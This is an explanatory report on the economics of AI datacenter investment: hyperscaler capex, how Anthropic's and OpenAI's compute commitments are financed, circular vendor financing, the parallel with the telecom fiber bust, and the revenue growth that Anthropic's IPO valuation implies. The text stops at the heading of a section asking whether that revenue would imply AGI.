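# How AI Investment Creates Pressure to Build Artificial General Intelligence, and Whether the Economics Support It

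## What are the companies building, and how much are they spending?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most economically valuable mental work at least as well as people. Several companies that train advanced AI models say their goal is to build it. A few very large technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on the datacenters where such models run. Some observers argue that only AGI could repay spending on this scale, so the financing itself pushes companies to build it. Analysts of AI revenue reply that ordinary AI products may earn enough, or that the money will not be recovered with or without AGI.

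AGI has no agreed test, and the choice of test affects the argument. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, defined AGI in its 2018 charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition requires systems to do better than people, not just match them, and does not exclude physical work. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported in December 2024 that under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest early investor, the two companies would treat AGI as reached once OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profit. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI.

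Forecasters use other tests. In a 2024 survey, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A question on the forecasting site Metaculus uses a fixed list of tasks, including passing a long Turing test and assembling a model car. A company could pass the $100 billion test with chatbots and coding tools that fail all the others, so "only AGI can repay this" is a much weaker claim under the Microsoft contract's definition than under the survey's.

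### What an AI datacenter contains

A datacenter is a building full of computers, along with the equipment that powers and cools them. AI datacenters use far more power in the same space than conventional ones. In a conventional datacenter, a rack (a cabinet of servers) draws about 5 to 10 kilowatts, and moving air keeps it cool. A rack of AI chips draws 80 to 120 kilowatts or more, according to *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), so operators increasingly use liquid cooling. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform thousands of calculations in parallel. Nvidia is the leading GPU designer, and Google designs its own AI chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU).

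Van Nieuwerburgh estimates the cost of a 200-megawatt campus, a plausible size for training new models. It holds roughly two thousand high-density racks and draws as much electricity as 150,000 to 200,000 American homes, almost around the clock. The building costs about $2.2 billion, at $11 million per megawatt, and substations and grid connections add about $0.4 billion. The computing equipment costs another $5.6 billion, if 70% of the capacity serves GPUs at $40 million per megawatt. The total is $8.2 billion, about two-thirds of it for computing equipment.

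Company reports show a similar tilt toward hardware. S&P Global (2026) reported that Alphabet, Google's parent, planned in July 2026 to put about 60% of the year's spending into servers and 40% into datacenters and networking. The Chinese financial news service 财联社 reported in *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026) that short-lived assets such as processors and GPUs made up about 75% of Microsoft's capital spending in July–September 2026, up from half in the same quarter of 2025. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October that the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds (D'Innocenzio, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, 2026). That pace amounts to more than two million chips a year.

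Companies use the same kinds of chip for training and inference. Training builds a model by running huge batches of computation over data, and it can happen wherever power is cheap and available, even far from customers. Inference means running a finished model to answer a request, and it often needs to happen near the user so that the reply comes quickly. Companies earn revenue mainly from inference, and they spend money on training to build models they hope to sell later.

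### How money moves from users to chip makers

The chain starts with the people and firms that use AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), describes two main ways they pay AI developers, the companies that train frontier models. Some buy a monthly or annual subscription for each user. Others connect their own software to a model and pay per million tokens. A token is a piece of text about the length of a word.

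Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing capacity rather than owning large datacenters. They rent either by the GPU-hour or under negotiated contracts that often set a minimum yearly spend, and they pay with revenue and money from investors. They rent mostly from hyperscalers, the very large cloud and datacenter owners: Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The first three hold about 65% of the world cloud market, according to Carpinelli and colleagues. Meta differs from the others because its datacenters mainly serve its own applications.

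Hyperscalers buy servers from assemblers such as Dell and Supermicro. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom design the AI chips, which are the most expensive parts, and TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea manufacture them. These suppliers earn their money when the hardware ships, but a hyperscaler has to earn back what it spent over the years it uses the hardware or rents it out. Nvidia's large profits therefore show that datacenter owners are buying, but not that they will recover what they paid.

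Several companies operate at more than one stage of the supply chain. Alphabet designs chips, owns datacenters, trains the Gemini models and has begun to sell complete TPU systems to others. Microsoft invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023 while supplying it with computing capacity. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, which runs its models largely on Amazon's cloud. Some of the rent a hyperscaler collects from an AI developer may therefore be money it invested in that developer. Carpinelli and colleagues note that hyperscalers do not formally separate AI from conventional cloud services in their revenue and profit, which makes this hard to trace.

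### Four accounting terms

Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets, which here are mainly chips, buildings and power equipment. Depreciation is the value those assets lose each year, which depends on how long they stay useful. Free cash flow is the cash a business generates from its operations minus its capex. A valuation is what investors judge a company to be worth, based on its share price or its latest private funding round.

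Alphabet's results for July–September 2026 show how the first three fit together. Its operations generated $42.3 billion in cash and it spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment, which left free cash flow of minus $9.1 billion. Yet it reported a profit of $26.2 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Both results are possible because accountants spread the cost of equipment over its useful life instead of deducting it all from profit when the company buys it. Depreciation for the quarter, on everything that Alphabet already owned, was only $8.4 billion. The cost of the new chips will reduce profit in later years, whether or not customers are paying to use them by then.

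One quarter's cash flow can be misleading, though. Tax payments, rising inventories and similar items moved Alphabet's cash flow by $21.2 billion compared with a year earlier, more than the whole shortfall, and its free cash flow over the preceding twelve months was still positive at $19.7 billion. Amazon (2026), by contrast, reported free cash flow of minus $42.4 billion for the full twelve months to September, despite operating cash flow of $168.3 billion, and attributed the fall mainly to purchases of property and equipment. Meta's free cash flow was also negative in the third quarter, while Microsoft's stayed positive.

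Valuations respond quickly to expectations. *AI capex boom* (2026), an editorial in the Indian newspaper Business Standard, reports that Alphabet lost about $500 billion of market value in a single trading session after publishing these results. No datacenter had closed, and the company was still highly profitable.

### Capital expenditure by company

The table below shows the five hyperscalers' capex in billions of dollars, which Wachter and Wachter (2026) compiled from company filings and management forecasts in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*. The last column updates 2026 with the guidance four of the companies gave alongside their October results, collected by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*. Oracle's entry in that column repeats the June figure.

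| Company | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, June compilation | 2026, October guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 180 | up to 205 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 175 | about 170 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135 | up to 145 |
| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 65 | 65 (June figure) |
| Total | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 | up to about 805 |

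Spending was flat in 2022 and 2023, then rose 51% in 2024 and 69% in 2025. The October guidance implies that it will slightly more than double in 2026.

These totals also cover Amazon's warehouses and delivery network, offices, and ordinary cloud services such as web hosting, although press accounts often label all of it AI spending. Amazon's $220 billion also pays for robots and satellites, as D'Innocenzio points out, although most of it goes to Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud division. None of the five companies publishes a clear split between AI and other spending. A crude estimate treats the 2022 total of $155 billion as ordinary spending and counts everything above it as AI, which gives about $650 billion for 2026. That could be too high, because ordinary spending has probably grown since 2022, or too low, because part of the 2022 total already went to AI.

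The totals also omit some AI spending. Wachter and Wachter estimate that five American firms not included in them spent roughly $40 billion in 2025 and will spend about $95 billion in 2026. One is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX. The other four are smaller firms, such as CoreWeave, that own datacenters and rent out computing capacity. When a hyperscaler rents from CoreWeave, it books the rent as an operating cost, so the hardware doesn't appear in the hyperscaler's capex. The totals exclude Chinese cloud companies too.

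The rows are not strictly comparable with one another, because American accounting rules do not define "capital expenditure" and each company draws the line for itself. The main differences are these:

- Amazon's $132 billion for 2025 is a gross figure. Subtracting what it received from equipment sales and incentives gives $128 billion, the number that some news reports use.
- Meta adds the principal that it repays on finance leases, which are long leases that work much like purchases on credit. This added $2.5 billion in 2025.
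- Oracle leaves out chips that its customers prepay for or supply themselves. Wachter and Wachter estimate that the computing equipment passing through its datacenters could be worth 1.3 to 2 times its reported capex when construction peaks.
- Microsoft's and Oracle's figures up to 2025 follow fiscal years that end in June and May, while their 2026 figures approximate the calendar year.

Microsoft's row needs the most care because the apparent jump from $65 billion to $170 billion overstates how fast its spending grew. The 2025 figure covers July 2024 to June 2025, while the 2026 figure covers the calendar year, so the increase reflects eighteen months of growth. The two figures probably also use different measures. Microsoft's capex for July–September 2026 was $45.2 billion, 30% more than a year before according to 财联社, which implies about $35 billion for the same quarter of 2025. Wachter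 and Wachter's cash-flow figure for that quarter is only $19.4 billion. Most of the gap presumably comes from finance leases, which Microsoft's headline number counts in full. These differences also make the five-company growth rate for 2026 somewhat too high, but the discrepancy is small compared with the rise in the total since 2023.

Wachter and Wachter estimate 2027 capex at $1,090 billion: $285 billion for Amazon, $255 billion for Alphabet, $250 billion for Microsoft, $195 billion for Meta and $105 billion for Oracle. None of the five had issued formal guidance for that year, so they based the estimates on leases that had not yet begun, customer contracts and recent growth. The figures estimate what the companies intend to spend, and the companies can still cut capex they have not contracted. So far, most revisions have been upward. Amazon and Alphabet both raised their 2026 plans after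 the first months of the year. Alphabet has said that 2027 will be higher again, and Amazon said on its October call with investors that it expects a significant increase (鲍, 2026, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*).

### Comparison with earlier construction booms

Economists usually compare investment booms by their share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. A boom's average share is always lower than its share in the peak year, so comparing one boom's average with another's peak would be misleading.

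Van Nieuwerburgh compares average annual investment as a share of GDP. Investment in American railroads averaged about 2.4% between 1865 and 1890, compared with 1.1% for electrification (1905–1925), 1.6% for the interstate highways (1956–1973) and 0.8% for telecom and fiber-optic networks (1996–2003). His figure for AI is 2.8% over 2025–2032, which would exceed them all.

Only the AI number is a projection. Van Nieuwerburgh starts from announced and planned projects that could add as much as 200 gigawatts of datacenter capacity in the United States, where about 50 gigawatts are installed today and 36 are under construction. He counts this as a thousand campuses at $8.2 billion each, or $8.2 trillion in total, and spreads it over eight years of growing GDP. Developers do not complete every project they announce, and access to the power grid can take years. If they built half of the 200 gigawatts,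 the same calculation would give about 1.4% of GDP a year, between the figures for electrification and the highways. His total could also be too low, because it counts the equipment in each campus once and leaves out the cost of replacing chips that wear out or become outdated before 2032.

Single-year figures depend more on money already spent. Wachter and Wachter estimate that the five hyperscalers' capex equaled 0.6% of American GDP in 2022 and 1.2% in 2025, and that it will reach 2.4% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027 if their forecasts hold. The October guidance would raise the 2026 share to about 2.6%. Wachter and Wachter put the peak of the telecom boom at about 1.5%. *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok, 2026), a note from the investment firm Apollo, gives 1.4% for hyperscalers in 2025, a consensus forecast of roughly 3% a year for 2027 to 2029, and a telecom peak of 1.2% in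 2000. By both estimates, AI spending in 2026 is well above the telecom peak, but it remains far below the housing boom, which reached 6.6% of GDP in 2005 by Slok's figures.

These yearly shares overstate AI's weight in the American economy because they divide worldwide spending by the GDP of one country. About half of the world's datacenter capacity is in the United States, and Carpinelli and colleagues found that much of the hardware installed there is imported. The worldwide total is still the right measure of how much the companies have staked, since their shareholders and lenders carry the risk wherever the datacenters are.

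The earlier booms also produced longer-lasting assets. American railroads had about 164,000 miles of track in 1890, and the network kept growing until 1916. Wachter and Wachter assume that AI capital loses a quarter of its value every year, which would mean that companies will have largely replaced today's hardware within four years. A railroad that overestimated demand could wait decades for traffic to catch up, but the owner of a GPU has only a few years to earn back its price before deciding whether to replace it.

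## Who has promised to pay for the datacenters, and who loses if AI revenue is late?

Until recently the hyperscalers paid for most of their datacenters with cash from advertising, retail, software and cloud services. In the twelve months to September 2026, that cash covered about four-fifths of Amazon's spending on property and equipment. In the last three of those months, it also fell short of such spending at Alphabet and Meta.

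A company with negative free cash flow has to use its savings, borrow or sell shares. That choice determines who loses money if AI revenue is lower than expected.

### Where the rest of the money comes from

A hyperscaler that sells bonds must repay them with interest from its whole income, however its AI business does. Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025. Bondholders lose money only if the entire company gets into financial trouble, so they accept a low interest rate.

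**Leases.** Hyperscalers can also rent datacenters that other companies build. A lease that has not yet begun does not count as capital expenditure, so capital expenditure totals leave out a large part of what the hyperscalers have promised to pay. By autumn 2026, Amazon had $165 billion in leases that had not yet begun, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Oracle disclosed $248 billion in such leases in December 2025, mostly for datacenters, with terms of 15 to 19 years.

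**Separate companies.** A special-purpose vehicle is a company that exists to own one set of assets and borrow against them. Meta used one in October 2025 for a $27 billion campus in Louisiana. Funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl took 80%, and Meta kept 20% and rents the campus. Meta can leave after four years, but it promised to compensate the investors, up to a limit, if the campus is then worth less than agreed. In Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026), the four lenders described a larger vehicle that will buy Broadcom's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027.

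**Private credit** is lending by investment funds rather than by banks or the public bond market. Blackstone's part of the $63 billion is an example. The funds usually accept more risk than banks and charge more for it.

AI developers depend most on **share sales**. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, while investors and lenders supplied $110.8 billion, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026). In November Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion by listing on the stock market, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). About 97% of the shares on offer were new, so nearly all the money went to the company (Anthropic, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Shareholders have no right to repayment, so a company can lose their money without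 defaulting.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, 2026 and amended it three times in November. The table lists its largest compute contracts. The terms come from *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Sean, Zinner, 2026) and *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026), which used successive versions of the prospectus.

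| Supplier | Amount, $ billion | Period | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, cloud | at least 121.3 | April 2026 – July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon, cloud | at least 110.0 | May 2026 – April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft, cloud | at least 44.9 | November 2026 – mid-2033 | After a serious breach, or for capacity Microsoft fails to deliver |
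| Broadcom, chip leases | about 161 | five-year leases | Only after a default |
| SpaceX, cloud | up to 120.5 | into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Google and others, further TPU capacity | 125 to 150 (estimate) | delivery 2028 – 2031 | Payment depends on delivery, pricing and deployment |

The Google, Amazon and Microsoft figures are minimums, and if Anthropic uses less than it promised Google or Amazon, it pays the difference. The SpaceX figure of $120.5 billion is a maximum. Spending there will reach about $3.1 billion a month, but Anthropic could end both SpaceX agreements by the middle of 2027, in which case they would cost it roughly $20 billion.

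Press totals differ because reporters used different versions of the filing and counted different contracts:

- **$518 billion.** Almazora's figure comes from a confidential draft that Reuters saw in September. It adds up six partners: Google ($111.1 billion), Amazon ($110 billion), Microsoft ($31.4 billion), Broadcom ($161.2 billion), xAI (up to $84.5 billion) and the chip designer AMD (more than $20 billion).
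- **$542–567 billion.** Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, added $417 billion of commitments to various providers to the estimate for further TPU capacity.
- **$630 billion.** Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counted seven contracts for cloud services and equipment leases.
- **$750 billion.** Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, started from at least $475 billion of cloud purchases and added chip leases.
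- **About $800 billion.** Parekh added up the amounts for each partner. Kahn's cloud total, the Broadcom leases and the top of the TPU estimate together come to $786 billion, so Parekh's figure probably includes all three.

Anthropic has since published its own total, which is higher than any of these. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases from the November 2 amendment. By November 10 the figure was $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic's table of obligations excludes the further TPU capacity, which would bring the total to more than $1 trillion.

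About $441 billion of this cannot be cancelled. Tully derived that figure from the October filing, and AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), which tracks individual contracts, found $441.7 billion in November. The three cloud minimums and the Broadcom leases make up nearly all of it. The $441 billion is 70% of Tully's total but only about half of Anthropic's own, larger total. The true amount may be higher, because AIStockWire's list covers only $671.5 billion of Anthropic's contracts and some of the leases it omits may also be non-cancellable.

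EconoTimes reports that Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion for compute in the twelve months after September 2026 and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, with most of the rest spread over 2031 to 2045. After the first year, the payments through 2030 average about $117 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in July–September was $17.0 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate. Revenue would have to grow by more than 70% to cover the average compute payment, before Anthropic paid its staff or anything else.

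Developers sign contracts like these because capacity bought at short notice costs much more. A developer that waits until demand is certain has to pay that higher price or lose customers because it has no capacity to offer. Anthropic, for example, made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Rijo reports that the company blamed the loss mainly on $5.0 billion of computing capacity rented short-term, along with a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations.

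Anthropic's customers have not made matching commitments to buy its services. Kahn found that about 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage, and that many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic told investors that to meet its own commitments, "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly." Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, so that it can still pay if demand falls short.

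### What OpenAI has promised

OpenAI has signed compute contracts worth $730.4 billion, by AIStockWire's count in November 2026. The largest are about $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft and about $138 billion with Amazon. The count uses face values and includes some contracts that only set an upper limit. No cancellation terms have been disclosed for most of the contracts by value, and OpenAI has made no public filing that would supply them. OpenAI's total is larger than AIStockWire's total for Anthropic, but nobody outside the companies can tell how much of it is binding.

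OpenAI's past figures are a reason to be cautious about treating announced commitments as fixed. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026 CNBC reported that the company was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. The figures cover different periods, so not all of the difference is a cut, but the larger one clearly included plans that OpenAI could revise.

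One of those plans involved Nvidia, which signed a letter of intent in September 2025 to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. The companies never turned the letter into a binding contract, though headline writers had treated the $100 billion much like a signed order. In February 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy $30 billion of OpenAI shares instead.

### Circular financing

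The Nvidia plan was an example of circular financing, in which a supplier puts money into a customer that then buys the supplier's products. Amazon's 2026 agreement with Anthropic shows how it works:

1. In April Amazon paid about $5.0 billion for non-voting shares in Anthropic. Amazon's accounts treat this as an investment, not an expense.
2. In the same month Anthropic committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036.
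3. Anthropic pays Amazon for computing capacity, and Amazon records the payments as cloud revenue.
4. As Anthropic reaches agreed levels of capacity, Amazon makes up to $15 billion more available, in blocks of $5 billion. After the stock-market listing, Amazon receives shares when Anthropic draws the money.
5. If investors value Anthropic more highly, Amazon's stake gains value too.

Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic can cover only part of what it has promised to spend with them. Amazon's new investment is at most $20 billion, or 18% of Anthropic's commitment to Amazon. Google has bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares and offered up to $20 billion more, which together equal about a quarter of the minimum Anthropic has promised to spend on Google's cloud. Anthropic has to get the rest from customers and other investors.

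Suppliers have long helped customers pay for their products, as carmakers do when they lend to car buyers. This vendor finance is ordinary, and the demand is real, when the buyer has enough income to repay, the terms are close to what an independent lender would offer, and the buyer would want the product anyway. It inflates demand when the buyer could not have bought without the supplier's money and has too few customers of its own. The supplier then reports the sale immediately but takes a loss later, when the buyer can't repay.

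By that standard, Anthropic's current purchases reflect real demand. In the third quarter, its revenue was $17.0 billion and its compute costs were $9.9 billion. Some of the revenue is circular as well, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft buy Anthropic's models, but so do many other kinds of businesses. The capacity due after 2027 is harder to judge because the customers who would pay for it do not exist yet.

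Anthropic's agreement with Broadcom carries more risk for the supplier. Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of promissory notes in place of cash rent for its chips, according to Rijo (2026), *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. The interest rate is 9%, or 13% during a breach of the agreement, and each quarter's interest is added to the debt. At 9%, a $1 billion rent bill deferred for two years would grow to about $1.19 billion. The rate looks like that of a commercial loan, but Broadcom would receive no cash during those two years. Dina (2026), in *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*, reported that Anthropic warns in its own filing that the loan creates potential conflicts of interest.

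### If revenue arrives two years late

The rough calculation below shows who would bear the losses if Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter level for two years before growing again.

Anthropic, the developer, would take in about $136 billion over the two years. It would owe about $188 billion for compute if the second year's bill matches the average for the period to 2030. Other costs would add about $45 billion if they continue at their third-quarter pace, excluding the donation charge. That would leave a shortfall of nearly $100 billion.

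Anthropic had $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and its listing added about $80 billion, so it could survive the delay with more than $110 billion left. If revenue fell 30% below its current level instead of holding steady, the shortfall would be about $140 billion, which it could still cover. A third flat year would be much harder, because compute alone would cost nearly twice its revenue and new investors would probably demand a far lower share price. OpenAI does not publish the accounts needed for a similar calculation.

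**The cloud provider.** Minimum payments protect the cloud provider from weak demand as long as the developer can pay, but they don't protect it from its own delays. Sean points out that the provider earns revenue from a minimum only as it builds, powers and hands over the capacity, and Anthropic can cancel any part of the Microsoft contract that Microsoft fails to deliver.

If a developer cannot pay, the damage to a supplier depends on the size of the contract relative to the supplier's revenue. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, divided the yearly value of each Anthropic contract by the supplier's revenue. The contracts equaled 1.5% of revenue for Amazon, 2.1% for Microsoft and 4.1% for Alphabet, but 39% for Broadcom and 63% for SpaceX. For Nscale, a young datacenter company, the yearly commitment was about 23 times its revenue. The largest cloud companies could absorb the loss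 of Anthropic as a customer, but Nscale probably could not.

Oracle is similarly exposed to OpenAI, which accounts for all of the roughly $300 billion that AIStockWire attributes to Oracle. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that OpenAI's contract with Oracle runs for about five years. Many of Oracle's datacenter leases run three times as long, so Oracle would still owe rent if OpenAI left or paid less after the contract ended.

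Amazon has more at stake as an investor in Anthropic than as its supplier. It valued its holding at $238.7 billion at the end of September, while Anthropic has committed to pay it $110 billion over ten years. If Anthropic lost half its value, Amazon's paper loss would be larger than the whole contract.

**The lender.** In the $63 billion Broadcom vehicle, a lease default would leave the lenders relying on chips that lose value every year. The banks are arranging the first-lien loans, which have the first claim on the vehicle's assets. Blackstone has committed to second-lien loans, which are repaid only after the first. Broadcom has promised to support the value of the chips up to the amount of the first-lien loans, so the banks are well protected as long as Broadcom can pay, and Blackstone is more exposed.

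Broadcom could lose in three ways at once: its largest lease customer would stop paying, the notes it had accepted as rent would lose value, and it would have to keep its promise to the vehicle. A chip supplier is usually protected from what happens after the hardware ships, but Broadcom has given up part of that protection by financing its customer.

Shareholders are paid last at every stage. Anthropic's shareholders would lose first, because selling new shares at a low price would shrink their stake even if the company never defaulted. Amazon's and Alphabet's shareholders would lose when those companies wrote down their Anthropic shares and idle equipment. Many people would bear these losses indirectly, through pension and index funds that hold shares in large technology companies.

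A delay can also do damage before anyone runs out of cash. Developers rely on lenders and investors to keep supplying money, and both may withdraw as soon as they expect others to.

### What happened to the owners of telecom fiber

In the late 1990s, telecom companies borrowed heavily to lay fiber-optic cable for internet traffic. Traffic grew quickly, but not enough to fill the cable. Prices collapsed, and most of the new fiber went unused for years.

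Investors once valued Global Crossing, one of the largest builders, at nearly $50 billion, and its network of undersea and land cables reached more than two dozen countries. In January 2002 it filed for bankruptcy, listing $22.4 billion of assets and $12.4 billion of debt. The next year Singapore Technologies Telemedia, a state-owned investor, bought 61.5% of the reorganized company for $250 million. The old shareholders received nothing, and creditors received the remaining shares and some cash and notes, together worth only a fraction of what they were owed.

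The cables kept working throughout. The new owners had paid so little for them that they could sell capacity cheaply and still hope for a profit. In 2011 the network operator Level 3 bought Global Crossing for about $3 billion, including its debt. Internet traffic had risen as originally forecast, but the people who paid for the network because of that forecast had lost their money.

Equipment makers made the telecom boom worse by lending to their customers. In 1998 Lucent agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a young telecom company, largely to buy Lucent's equipment. Winstar never had enough paying customers to cover its debts, and it went bankrupt in 2001 after Lucent refused to lend it more. A buyer later bought most of its assets for $42.5 million. Anthropic's revenue already exceeds its compute costs, so the comparison fits AI only if developers' sales stall while the promised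 capacity keeps arriving.

AI datacenters would also be less durable assets than the cables were. Their buildings, substations and grid connections can serve a new owner for decades, as the cables did, but the computing equipment, which makes up about two-thirds of a campus's cost, ages much faster. Someone who bought a bankrupt datacenter after two years of slow revenue would get a useful site with old chips, so the original lenders would probably recover less than the durability of the buildings suggests.

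### How central banks and the IMF judge the risk

In October 2025 the chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, said the AI boom could end in a crash, as the dot-com boom did. He thought a crash was unlikely to cause a wider financial crisis, because companies were not paying for the boom with debt. Shareholders would lose money, but their losses would not necessarily spread to banks.

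The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of December 2025 cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure spending could exceed $5 trillion over five years, with about half of the money coming from outside the companies, mostly as debt. The Bank warned that as AI companies and credit markets become more closely linked, a fall in share prices could lead to losses on loans.

In 2026, the financing of AI investment has moved closer to the Bank of England's description. Amazon's cash flow no longer covers its investment, and banks and private credit funds have agreed to lend tens of billions of dollars against chips leased to a single developer. Gourinchas's argument still applies to much of the spending, because the largest hyperscalers remain very profitable and pay for most of it themselves. It applies least to Oracle, to smaller datacenter companies such as Nscale, and to financing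 vehicles whose only income is rent from an AI developer.

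## What do the companies' valuations assume about future AI?

Shareholders are paid last if AI revenue arrives late. Even so, investors ordered close to seven times the number of Anthropic shares on offer in November 2026, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*. They were paying mostly for profits Anthropic has yet to earn. The price indicates roughly how large those profits must become, but gives much less indication of what kind of AI would have to produce them.

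### How a share price contains a forecast

A share entitles its owner to part of a company's future profits. Investors pay less for profits that come later, because they have to wait for the money and may never receive it. The annual return they require determines how much less they pay. An investor who requires 12% a year would pay $89 today for an expected $100 in one year, and $32 for an expected $100 in ten years. An investor who requires 8% would pay $46 for the same ten-year payment.

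Investors base the return they require on what they can earn with little risk. Ten-year US government bonds yielded 5.02% on December 4, 2026, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). An investor who requires 12% from an AI developer is therefore asking for about seven percentage points a year as payment for risk. If bond yields rise and that payment stays the same, share prices fall even when profit forecasts haven't changed.

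Investors often value a mature company at a multiple of its yearly earnings. This does not work for Anthropic yet, because it reported a net loss of $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026 (Garfinkle, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom*). The loss came from an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares. Anthropic recorded the charge because its shares had become more valuable (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). It is more useful to choose a date by which the company should be mature and work out what it must earn by then to justify today's price.

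### What Anthropic's listing price requires

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had first proposed. Dina reports that this valued the company at about $1.49 trillion on a fully diluted basis, which counts shares promised to employees and others as well as those already issued. Rounding to $1.5 trillion, the calculation has four steps:

1. Investors require 12% a year and receive no dividends, so the whole return has to come from the share price. After ten years the company must be worth $1.5 trillion × 1.12¹⁰, or about $4.7 trillion.
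2. If investors then pay 25 times yearly earnings, the company must earn about $186 billion a year.
3. If a quarter of revenue becomes profit after tax, revenue must be about $745 billion a year.
4. Anthropic's revenue in July–September 2026 came to $68 billion at an annual rate. It would have to grow elevenfold, or 27% a year for ten years.

Required revenue equals valuation × (1 + required return)^years ÷ (earnings multiple × profit margin). The next table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last two rows.

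| Assumption changed | Revenue needed, $ billion | Multiple of current revenue | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 745 | 11 | 27% |
| Required return of 8% | 518 | 7.6 | 23% |
| Required return of 15% | 971 | 14 | 30% |
| Earnings multiple of 35, or margin of 35% | 532 | 7.8 | 23% |
| Earnings multiple of 15, or margin of 15% | 1,242 | 18 | 34% |
| Number of shares grows 3% a year | 1,002 | 15 | 31% |
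| Five years to maturity instead of ten | 423 | 6.2 | 44% |
| 8% return, multiple of 35, margin of 35% | 264 | 3.9 | 15% |
| 15% return, multiple of 15, margin of 15% | 2,697 | 40 | 44% |

The last two rows differ by a factor of ten, although neither uses an absurd number. The revenue that the valuation "requires" therefore depends heavily on the assumptions used to calculate it.

The profit margin is one of the hardest assumptions to judge. Microsoft and Alphabet have earned margins above 25% in recent years, but they spend a smaller share of their revenue on computing than Anthropic does. Mowshowitz cites an adjusted operating margin of 11% for Anthropic's third quarter, before tax and excluding some costs.

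The assumption of no dilution is almost certainly too generous. When a company issues new shares, it dilutes its shareholders because each old share then represents a smaller part of the company. Anthropic (2026) reported that its offering grew to $93.5 billion after the banks used their option to buy more shares, and that it received $91.6 billion of this. It also sold $26.0 billion of shares privately to seven firms, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom. Across the two sales, it issued about 1.4 billion new shares, close to 8% of the fully diluted total.

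Those sales brought in cash, so they did not make existing shareholders 8% poorer. But if Anthropic spends the money on compute and later has to sell more shares, its profits will be divided among more shares. Paying employees in shares also increases the number of shares, but brings in no cash.

To grow 27% a year for ten years, Anthropic would have to outpace Amazon's growth from 2014 to 2024. Amazon's sales rose 22% a year over that decade, from $89 billion to $638 billion, starting from a slightly larger base than Anthropic's. But Anthropic is growing much faster than 27% a year now. By Mowshowitz's account, its third-quarter revenue was about 45% higher than its second-quarter revenue. If revenue doubled over the next year, it could grow an average of 21% a year over the following nine and still reach $745 billion.

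### Would revenue of $745 billion imply AGI?

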